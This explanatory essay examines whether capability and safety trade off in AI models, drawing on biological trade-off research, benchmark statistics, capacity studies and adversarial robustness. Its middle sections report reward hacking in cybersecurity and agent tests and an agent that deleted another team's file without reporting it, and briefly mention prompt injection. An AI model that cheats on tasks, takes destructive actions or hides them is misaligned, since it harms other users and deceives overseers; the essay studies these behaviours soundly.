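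Withdrawing inferior AI models can create a negative correlation between capability and safety. For example, four imaginary models might have capability and safety scores of 30 and 50, 50 and 30, 50 and 70, and 70 and 50. Across all four, the correlation is zero. But the third model is as capable as the second and safer, and the fourth is as safe as the first and more capable. If developers withdraw the first and second models, the correlation across the remaining two is −1. More generally, if developers withdraw every model that is inferior to another in this way, any remaining model that is more capable than another must also be less safe.

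The exception is when a single type beats all the others, because selection then leaves no variation in which to see a slope. The argument also requires selection to remove inferior types thoroughly. Oikos notes that migration can keep them in a population, and that trade-offs between performance in different environments are rarer and weaker than biologists tend to expect.

AI developers and their customers tend to drop dominated models too, so a chart of the leading models on the market shows only those that survived this selection. A downward slope on the chart may reflect only how developers choose which models to release, not which models they could build.

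### The common factor in AI benchmarks

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the closest AI equivalent of an animal's acquired energy. Models in public use differ in training compute by factors of thousands or more. In the Y-model, variation that wide makes almost all traits correlate positively across models, even when those traits trade off within each model.

Positive correlations are even more likely with compute than with energy. An animal cannot reuse the energy it puts into an egg, but a training step that improves one ability may improve several others without extra compute, because a model that learns grammar or arithmetic can use it in many tasks. A positive correlation between abilities may therefore come from these shared gains as well as from differences in resources between models, and benchmark scores alone do not separate the two.

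Researchers do find positive correlations. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of roughly 100 public language models on standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That single combination accounted for about 80% of the variation. Within a model family, this combined score rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

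Those models are now far behind the leading ones, but the common factor has become a routine measuring tool. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It estimates a capability level for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, much as an examiner might to compare students who took different exams. This works only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

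Abilities can compete severely even when they share a common factor of this kind. Suppose training for poetry always reduces a model's skill in chess. A large model may still be better at both than a small one, so a chart of poetry scores against chess scores that includes both sizes will slope upward. The natural remedy is to subtract each model's general level and look at what remains. A model that is better at poetry than its general level predicts might then be worse at chess than predicted.

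Subtracting each model's general level from its benchmark scores can create a negative correlation by arithmetic alone, as happens with shares of a fixed total. Suppose there are only two benchmarks and the general level is their average. A model that scores 80 and 60 has an average of 70, so it is 10 above on one and 10 below on the other. Every model's two remainders are equal and opposite in this way, so they have a correlation of −1 across models even if the two abilities have never competed for anything. Adding more benchmarks weakens the effect but does not remove it. A fair test has to estimate the general level from benchmarks other than the two in question, and even then it cannot remove influences that nobody measured, such as the quality of the training data.

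### When a safety score measures capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety benchmarks measure the same common factor. They calculated a general capability score for dozens of models and correlated it with each model's results on a range of safety benchmarks. Results on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. One was a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, on which a model that knows more has an advantage. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe, because a model that knows more biology and chemistry also knows more that could help someone make a weapon.

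Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets bigger, a developer can report better safety without having done any work on it. Ren and colleagues recommended measures of safety that researchers can separate from general capability.

A strong positive correlation between safety and capability has several possible explanations. The safety test may actually measure knowledge. More capable models may really be safer, for instance because they understand instructions better. Or the developers with the most compute may also do the most safety training. Only in the last case does *A* play the same role as in the Y-model, and each hour of safety training might still reduce capability somewhat. None of these explanations shows that safety can be improved without losing capability.

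Since then, researchers have put more effort into measuring how AI agents behave during a task, where knowing more does not guarantee a better score. One such behaviour is cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good result through a forbidden or unintended shortcut. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how often models broke the rules while searching for a hidden text in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs each included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

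News reports differ on how cheating relates to capability. CyberScoop wrote that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute more cautiously, as saying that training techniques substantially shape cheating and that it is "not just raw capability". The cautious version fits the evidence better. With 475 runs, chance alone can move a rate of 12% by about three percentage points either way, so the three GPT models are hard to tell apart. All the models were also recent and strong. We can learn little about the effect of capability from a handful of similarly capable models, just as we could learn little about how height affects weight from a sample of adult men of similar height.

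### What the cheating rates can show

A larger comparison followed in December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Some of the results follow.

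| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models and has the lowest cheating rate, so a model at this level of capability does not have to cheat often on tasks like these. Similarly, the whiptail lizard shows that an animal can have both speed and stamina.

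GPT-6.2 Astra might have been more capable without whatever training reduced its cheating, so the result does not rule out a trade-off between honesty and capability. Testing this would require a second version of the same model without that training. Comparing it with Grok or Gemini would not settle the question, because the developers use different data, amounts of compute and methods, and any of these could account for a gap in cheating.

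The 20 models are also not 20 independent cases. The top seven all come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and successive models from one company share data, methods and staff, much as related lizards share a body plan. One could follow the lizard researchers and look at changes within each line of descent. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% in Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% in Claude Opus 5.5, which is more informative than a comparison between companies. But much may have changed between those two versions, and the figures are rough. Faisal gives the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%.

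The ranking also depends on which kind of safety is measured. In Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest. The correlation between safety and capability could be quite different depending on which of these two tests is used to measure safety.

Cheating can also distort the capability score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rate. On a chart of pass rates against cheating, each successful cheat would count twice, once as cheating and once as capability. More capable models would then appear to cheat more even if honest ability had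 no connection with cheating.

### Changing one thing at a time

Kouremetis also compared each model with itself by giving it the same tasks under three prompts. One had no rule against cheating, one had a short prohibition, and one listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. Overall, cheating fell from 33.0% with no rule to 8.5% with the most detailed prompt, although it rose in four models. Training data and compute cannot explain these changes, because each model's parameters stayed the same.

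This design holds *A* constant, which comparisons between models cannot do, but it tests only the effect of a prompt. To test the effect of training, a researcher can copy a base model, change one thing in the copy's training and measure both properties in each version, as before-and-after tests of safety training do. A second copy should receive the same amount of further training on neutral material, since any additional training might disturb an ability. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

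Biologists can do something similar by breeding. To find out whether greater speed reduces stamina, they can breed several lines from only the fastest animals in each generation, breed other lines from parents chosen at random, and give all the lines the same food. If stamina falls in the fast lines but not in the random ones, the link is inherited and does not come from differences in feeding or habitat. Roff and Fairbairn expected such experiments to give more direct tests of how trade-offs evolve than the comparisons between wild populations that biologists had mostly relied on.

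Selection experiments sometimes reveal a cost. When breeders selected mouse-ear cress, a small laboratory plant, for earlier flowering, it also produced fewer seeds, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Life history traits are shaped by trade-offs*. Garland and colleagues point to greyhounds and pit bulls, in which a functional conflict between running and fighting seems to have emerged during breeding. The dogs are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because people bred one for racing and the other for fighting, so neither breed shows what would have happened if breeders had selected for both.

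Selective breeding would be a more demanding test. Breeders could select one line of animals for speed, another for stamina and a third for both. If the third line eventually matched each specialist line at its own task, there would be no trade-off within that range. If it kept falling short over many generations while the specialists continued to improve, that would suggest that the animals cannot combine the two traits at that level, and not just that they usually don't.

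The equivalent experiment is easier with neural networks, because a researcher can start with three identical copies of a network. One copy learns the first task, another learns the second, and the third gets as much training on each task as the copy that learned only that task. If the third copy does worse than each specialist at that specialist's task, the researcher can repeat the experiment with a larger network. If the gap shrinks, the tasks were probably competing for capacity in the smaller network. If it stays the same, the cause may be the training method or the tasks themselves.

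## Abilities that share a limited number of parameters

A network trained on two tasks may do worse than two networks trained on one task each, simply because it has too few parameters to learn both tasks well. Developers fix the number of parameters before training begins, and everything the network learns has to fit in them. The amount a network can hold is its capacity. This is the closest thing a network has to an animal's energy budget, and like energy, it forces a trade-off only when there is none to spare.

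A parameter, unlike a unit of energy, can contribute to many abilities at once. How much two abilities compete therefore depends on how much information a parameter can hold and how many parameters the abilities can share.

### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure a network's capacity by training it on material that can only be memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people with random birth dates, universities and employers. A model cannot work out a random birth date, so its correct answers reflect stored information. The researchers measured this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

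The models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But the models reached that rate only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

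In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings of tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers measured memory as the number of bits that a trained model's predictions would save in describing each string. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 strings.

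The figure depends on the material and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for networks that had to memorise random labels. In all three studies, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

A network trained on random strings stops storing more once it is full. Ordinary text has patterns, and Morris and colleagues found that models trained on it got worse at predicting new text as the amount of training text approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. One explanation is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to use the same stored information for many passages, and that information also helps it predict new ones. A full network can therefore still gain abilities by replacing separate records with general rules, whereas an animal can rarely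 find a similar way to do more with the same energy.

A network can also store too little because training uses its capacity badly. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk text in a ratio of one to seven. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the models stored about 20 times less useful information than they did without the junk. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had the same number of parameters in both cases, so better-labelled data could recover much of the lost information.

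### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers. The length of the list is called the layer's width, and a list of 1,000 numbers describes a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in that space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

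If two features are stored along directions at right angles, a change in one feature does not affect the reading of the other. But a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if it lets the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the network also gets faint readings of others that are absent.

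Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. They varied the features' sparsity, or how often each one is absent. When all the features were usually present, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

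The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of its neighbours. For the other two features the reading is about −0.81, which the network's last step changes to zero. That step can also subtract a small constant to suppress the faint positive readings. But when two features are present with an absent one between them, the absent feature gets 0.31 from each side, 0.62 in total, and appears to be present. If each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, any given pair occurs together in only 1% of inputs, so this mistake is rare and the extra storage is worth it.

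Superposition thus lets a network divide a fixed number of dimensions finely among its features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this division as a budget. Each feature gets a share of capacity between 0 and 1, and the shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. The loss is lowest when a little more capacity would reduce it equally for every partly stored feature. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than this. An animal that divided its energy so as to leave the most offspring would follow the same rule.

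Interference may have other harmful effects, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) links it to how easily small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network. The important factor for capacity is how quickly the harm from interference decreases as a network grows.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in a similar toy network, in which some features were much more common than others, as some words are in a language. When they suppressed superposition, the network stored the most common features and left out the rest, so its loss depended on how common the missing features were. When they encouraged superposition, the network stored all the features, and the loss came mainly from interference and was inversely proportional to the width over a wide range of feature frequencies.

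If many directions spread out as evenly as possible in *m* dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√*m*. The loss from interference depends on the square of the overlap, which is about 1/*m*. The overlap is about 0.03 with 1,000 dimensions and about 0.016 with 4,000, so a network four times as wide has about a quarter of the loss.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. This is good evidence that interference limits real models, though the toy network leaves out most of what a language model does between input and output. The pattern may also weaken above about 70 billion parameters, where the developers of these families mostly added layers instead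 of width.

### How much larger a model must be to learn more languages

Languages are a convenient test of shared capacity because researchers can add them one at a time and measure each in the same way. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of one size on between 7 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text. Beyond 15, performance fell across all the languages, a pattern they called the "curse of multilinguality". On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

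They also found that extra capacity could lift the curse. When they widened the network from 768 to 960 dimensions, a 30-language model matched the narrower 7-language model. A 100-language model still lagged behind, even with 1,152 dimensions. The researchers attributed this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 tokens, so that each language got a smaller share.

Later work measured the cost more exactly. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For a model trained equally on *K* languages, they fitted the loss in each language with the formula

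loss = *L* + *A* · *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* · *K*^ψ / *D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens in that language. *L* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. The exponent φ came out at 0.11, so each added language increases the demand for capacity a little. The exponent ψ came out at −0.04, which means that languages help one another enough for each to need slightly less text of its own.

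Now suppose a developer wants *r* times as many languages with no loss in any of them. The cheapest way is to keep each term at its old value. For the parameter term, this requires

*A*(*rK*)^φ / *N*′^α = *AK*^φ / *N*^α

and therefore

*N*′ / *N* = *r*^(φ/α)

Longpre and colleagues calculate that to handle four times as many languages, the model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language than before.

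We can use the same formula to estimate how much the languages share parameters. If they shared none, each would have *N*/*K* parameters to itself, and φ would equal α. The fourfold example implies that φ is only about a quarter of α. By this estimate, a model of 50 languages needs about two and a half times as many parameters as a model of one, whereas 50 separate models would need 50 times as many in total.

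Sharing parameters greatly reduces the size of the system that a developer has to run, but hardly reduces the compute needed to train it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so four times as many languages need 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8 times as much. Training four separate models, each on its own group of languages, would take 4 times as much.

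### Which languages help each other

Pairs of languages vary widely around this average. Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language with a model of the same size trained half on that language and half on another. They counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to match the loss that the single-language model reached after 42 billion tokens. If it needed 84 billion, half of them in the language being tested, the second language neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. The score is +0.5 if it needed only 63 billion and −0.5 if it needed 105 billion. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from experiments that used less compute.

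Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs, probably because languages with a common script can share tokens. Both averages are negative, so a typical pair still competes at this model size of 2 billion parameters.

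How much one language helped another was almost uncorrelated with how much help it got in return (−0.11 across all the pairs). English also seems to benefit less from other languages than they do from it. An energy budget has no counterpart to this one-sided help.

As the number of parameters grew, language pairs that interfered with each other did so less, with scores moving towards zero, while scores for pairs that already helped each other rose modestly. A shortage of capacity would produce this pattern. If two languages required the same feature to work in incompatible ways, more parameters would help only if the network used them to build separate features.

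Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, asked how much capacity languages need in principle. They studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text's meaning. A good multilingual embedding should arrange concepts the same way in every language and place translations close together but still distinct.

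They proved that this is possible if every language uses the same dimensions for the concepts and a few extra dimensions hold a tag for the language. The number of sufficiently distinct tags grows exponentially with the number of extra dimensions, so the number of extra dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. About 30 are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly as many as exist. Embeddings in real models usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

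The proof assumes that all languages express the same concepts, which is only roughly true. It also shows only that a good arrangement exists, and training may not find it. Bafna and colleagues trained small models on up to 100 languages under eight sets of conditions. In four of them, every measure of quality fell as languages were added. In the other four, where the tested languages generally still had plenty of text, at least one measure held steady or improved. Part of the curse may therefore be competition for training data. When the total amount of text is fixed, each new language leaves less for the others, however large the network is.

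### What half the parameters cost

Languages have a great deal in common. To see how bad competition for capacity could be, suppose that two tasks have nothing in common and each gets half of the network. How much worse would the network perform on each task than if that task had the whole network?

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula for the loss of language models in which the parameter term is

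406 / *N*^0.34

A later fit gave a similar exponent, 0.35 ± 0.02. Halving *N* multiplies this term by 2^0.34, or about 1.27, so the loss from having too few parameters rises by about 27% whatever the size of the network. But that loss is much smaller in a large network. The table gives both figures in nats, the usual unit of loss for language models.

| Parameters in the whole network | Loss from limited parameters | Extra loss with half of them |
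|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 0.009 |

An extra 0.09 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 9% less probability on average, and an extra 0.009 nats means about 0.9% less. The calculation holds the amount of training text fixed and applies a formula for general text to each task. The last row also goes far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to, so it is a rough guide.

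If two abilities compete only for capacity, having both should reduce performance less as networks grow. In the largest models, the loss should be small even when the abilities share nothing, and smaller still when they overlap. A large loss in such a model probably has another cause, such as two tasks pulling the same parameters in opposite directions during training.

Memory for facts is an exception. Random facts have nothing in common, and the number a network can store is proportional to its number of parameters, so half a network holds half as many facts, whatever its size. The facts that no longer fit barely affect a large model's average loss, because they are mostly rare. A larger model solves the problem only if it has room for all the facts that matter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would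 take about a trillion parameters if the model saw each fact 100 times.

### Where capacity still runs short

Many models in daily use are small because they have to run cheaply or on a phone. In the table, the penalty for losing half the parameters is more than 20 times as large for a network of 100 million parameters as for a network of a trillion. The multilingual results show the same pattern, with the greatest loss from adding languages in the smallest models.

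Developers also compress models through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Up to a point, this removes only spare capacity. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision stored nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li found that trained models compressed to 8 bits per parameter still held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but those compressed to 4 bits held only 0.7. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold about 5 billion bits of knowledge instead of 14 billion.

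Abilities that fit together in the original model may therefore compete in a compressed copy. Allen-Zhu and Li used only one method of compression, and a better one might lose less. They also measured stored facts, which may be more fragile than general skills. Still, a developer who tests only the full-precision model could miss the loss.

Developers can also save money by activating only part of a network at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used just 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Ordinary models with the same total stored only about 1.3 times as much knowledge. Storage capacity therefore depends far more on the total number of parameters than on the number used for each token, so a developer can add capacity without adding much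 to the cost of each answer.

A model with spare capacity can run out of it if it is trained on enough text. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, and the text is nearly 2,000 times larger. Text is repetitive and compresses well, but not nearly that much, so the model can store only part of the information in it.

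Longpre and colleagues found a possible sign of this limit. They took a model with 2 billion parameters, already trained on about 420 languages, and trained it further on just one. At first it performed much better than a new model of the same size trained only on that language, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers did not determine why. The multilingual model may still have been using capacity for the other languages, or its earlier training may have left it at a poor starting point.

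Even a large network can run short of capacity if training changes only a small part of it. To adapt a model with less computation, developers often freeze its parameters and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored at least 2 bits per adapter parameter. At that rate, an adapter with a million parameters could store about 2 million bits of new facts, however much unused capacity the frozen network has. If a developer uses one adapter to teach a model both a new skill and safer behaviour, the two could compete for its capacity. Training a larger adapter would test whether they do.

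## Resistance to adversarial inputs and its cost in accuracy

Competition for capacity should fade as networks grow, but a functional conflict may persist because the two tasks have conflicting requirements. Image classifiers that resist deliberate tampering usually do worse on ordinary pictures. This is the best-studied trade-off in machine learning and the closest candidate for a functional conflict. Researchers have proved that the loss is unavoidable for some kinds of data, but they disagree about whether photographs are among them.

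### Attacks and the usual defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. Attackers often find the change by using the gradient to adjust an image's pixels in small steps that raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. They don't change any pixel by more than a fixed limit ε.

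Adversarial training uses these attacks as a defence. At each step, the training program first searches for the change that most increases the loss on each example, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed examples. Ordinary training minimises the average of loss(*x*, *y*) over inputs *x* with labels *y*. Adversarial training minimises the average of

the largest value of loss(*x* + *c*, *y*) over all changes *c* no larger than ε

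Adversarial training makes a network more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 93.8% of the unaltered test images correctly (its standard accuracy), but none of them under attack (its robust accuracy). An adversarially trained network had a standard accuracy of 83.5% and a robust accuracy of 43.5%.

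### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple kind of data to show how such a loss could be unavoidable. Each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals the class with probability *p*, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each of the *d* weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a small average, +η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

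With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature indicates the right class only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is right more than 99% of the time because most of the noise cancels out. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the average of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

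Theorem 2.1 of the paper gives the cost. Against an attacker with ε of at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is at least 99% accurate is at most 19% robust.

We can check this figure by counting. The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary examples. A classifier that makes mistakes on at most 1% of all examples can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must follow the weak features over the reliable one in at least four-fifths of them. When an attack reverses the weak features and the reliable feature is right, the example looks just like an ordinary example of the other class in which the reliable feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times out of five, but now they give the wrong answer. It is therefore right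 on at most a fifth of these attacked examples, which make up 95% of the total, so they add at most 19% to its accuracy under attack. In the other 5%, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong class, and the classifier could get those right only by making more mistakes on ordinary examples.

| Standard accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
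| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has the accuracies in the top row. Each point of standard accuracy gained beyond that lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

The conflict comes from the data. A classifier must follow the weak features to be accurate but ignore them to be robust, much as running and breathing make opposite demands on an iguana's ribs. The theorem covers every possible classifier, so a bigger network, a better training method or unlimited examples would not help. The conflict would largely disappear if the data contained several more reliable features that were wrong on different examples, because a classifier could then combine those and ignore the weak ones.

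Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple classifiers of handwritten digits. As they let a classifier use more of the weakly informative pixels, its standard accuracy rose and its robustness fell. They also found that adversarial training made networks less accurate on unaltered images when they used the full training sets, but more accurate when they used few training examples. This improvement appeared especially for digits, perhaps because adversarial training stopped the networks from relying on accidental details.

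### Other data with an unavoidable cost

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even without thousands of weak features. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies classes that follow overlapping bell curves. When two classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, but when one is more common, no classifier is best at both, whatever the training method, computing power or number of examples.

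Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement to separate a common class from a rare one, and the common class is nine times as frequent. The measurement averages −1 in the common class and +1 in the rare one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The classifier assigns everything above a cut-off to the rare class, and a cut-off of 1.10 gives the fewest errors on unaltered inputs. An attacker who can move each measurement by 0.5 in effect brings the two averages to −0.5 and +0.5, which raises the best cut-off to 2.20. Using that cut-off produces more errors on unaltered inputs than using 1.10.

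| Cut-off | Errors on ordinary data | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| 2.20 | 8.9% | 9.9% |

Raising the cut-off reduces errors on the common class, which matters more when the classes are hard to tell apart, but it misclassifies most of the rare class. If the classes were equally common, both cut-offs would be zero.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derives a more general rule: robustness costs accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth. A smooth predictor is one whose output changes little when its input changes little. For two common measures of loss, every predictor satisfies

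ordinary loss + loss under attack ≥ *S* / 6

where *S* is the average, over inputs, of the largest squared change that the attacker can produce in the output. If every accurate predictor has a large *S*, then every accurate predictor does badly under attack. The rule turns the dispute over photographs into a more precise question, namely whether a classifier can be both smooth and accurate on them.

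### Are photographs like this?

Yang and colleagues argued that it can. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard image sets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distance between two training images of different classes in each set.

| Images | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
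|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For the last two sets, they first removed a few duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance in the table is more than twice the attack limit. They then proved that when whole classes are separated in this way, a smooth classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust. It assigns each image to the class containing the nearest possible image. An attack that moves an image by less than half the distance between classes leaves it closer to its own class than to any other.

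They also replied directly to Tsipras and colleagues. The two classes overlap in the invented data because the random noise has no upper limit. The theorem also applies only if the attacker can shift each weak feature by the whole distance between its two class averages. Attacks on photographs are much smaller than the distances in the table.

The reply is weaker than it looks because the invented data would pass the same distance test. If we drew 100,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, every pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. Random points in so many dimensions are nearly always far apart. Yet the theorem rules out an accurate and robust classifier for these data, so distances between sampled images cannot show that one exists for photographs in general. Yang and colleagues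 acknowledge that their conclusion extends to all future images only if the samples represent the full range of images.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, point out that human vision is usually accurate and is not disturbed by tiny changes, so a system with both properties exists. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument. On some benchmarks people are less accurate than machines, possibly because the machines use fragile details that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can be both robust and highly accurate, but not that a robust classifier can match the most accurate machines.

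### How large the gap is now

Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how accurate the same network would have been without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests all of them with the same set of attacks. For 184 of them, it gives the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a related architecture. The gaps between the robust and ordinary networks are in percentage points of standard accuracy.

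| Images and limit on the attack | Robust models | Mean gap | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, overall distance of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel by 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, each pixel by 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The mean gaps in accuracy range from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but more than half of the matches are approximate. One common robust network has 70 layers, and Bunzel compares it with a narrower ordinary network that has 40. If a larger ordinary network would have been more accurate, the true gap is wider than the one in the table.

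The largest figure, however, is probably too high. The most robust model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 75.13% accurate, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its match. The match would then be 95.34% accurate, which is exactly the figure Bunzel uses for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The exact matches are more reliable, although there are only ten for CIFAR-100.

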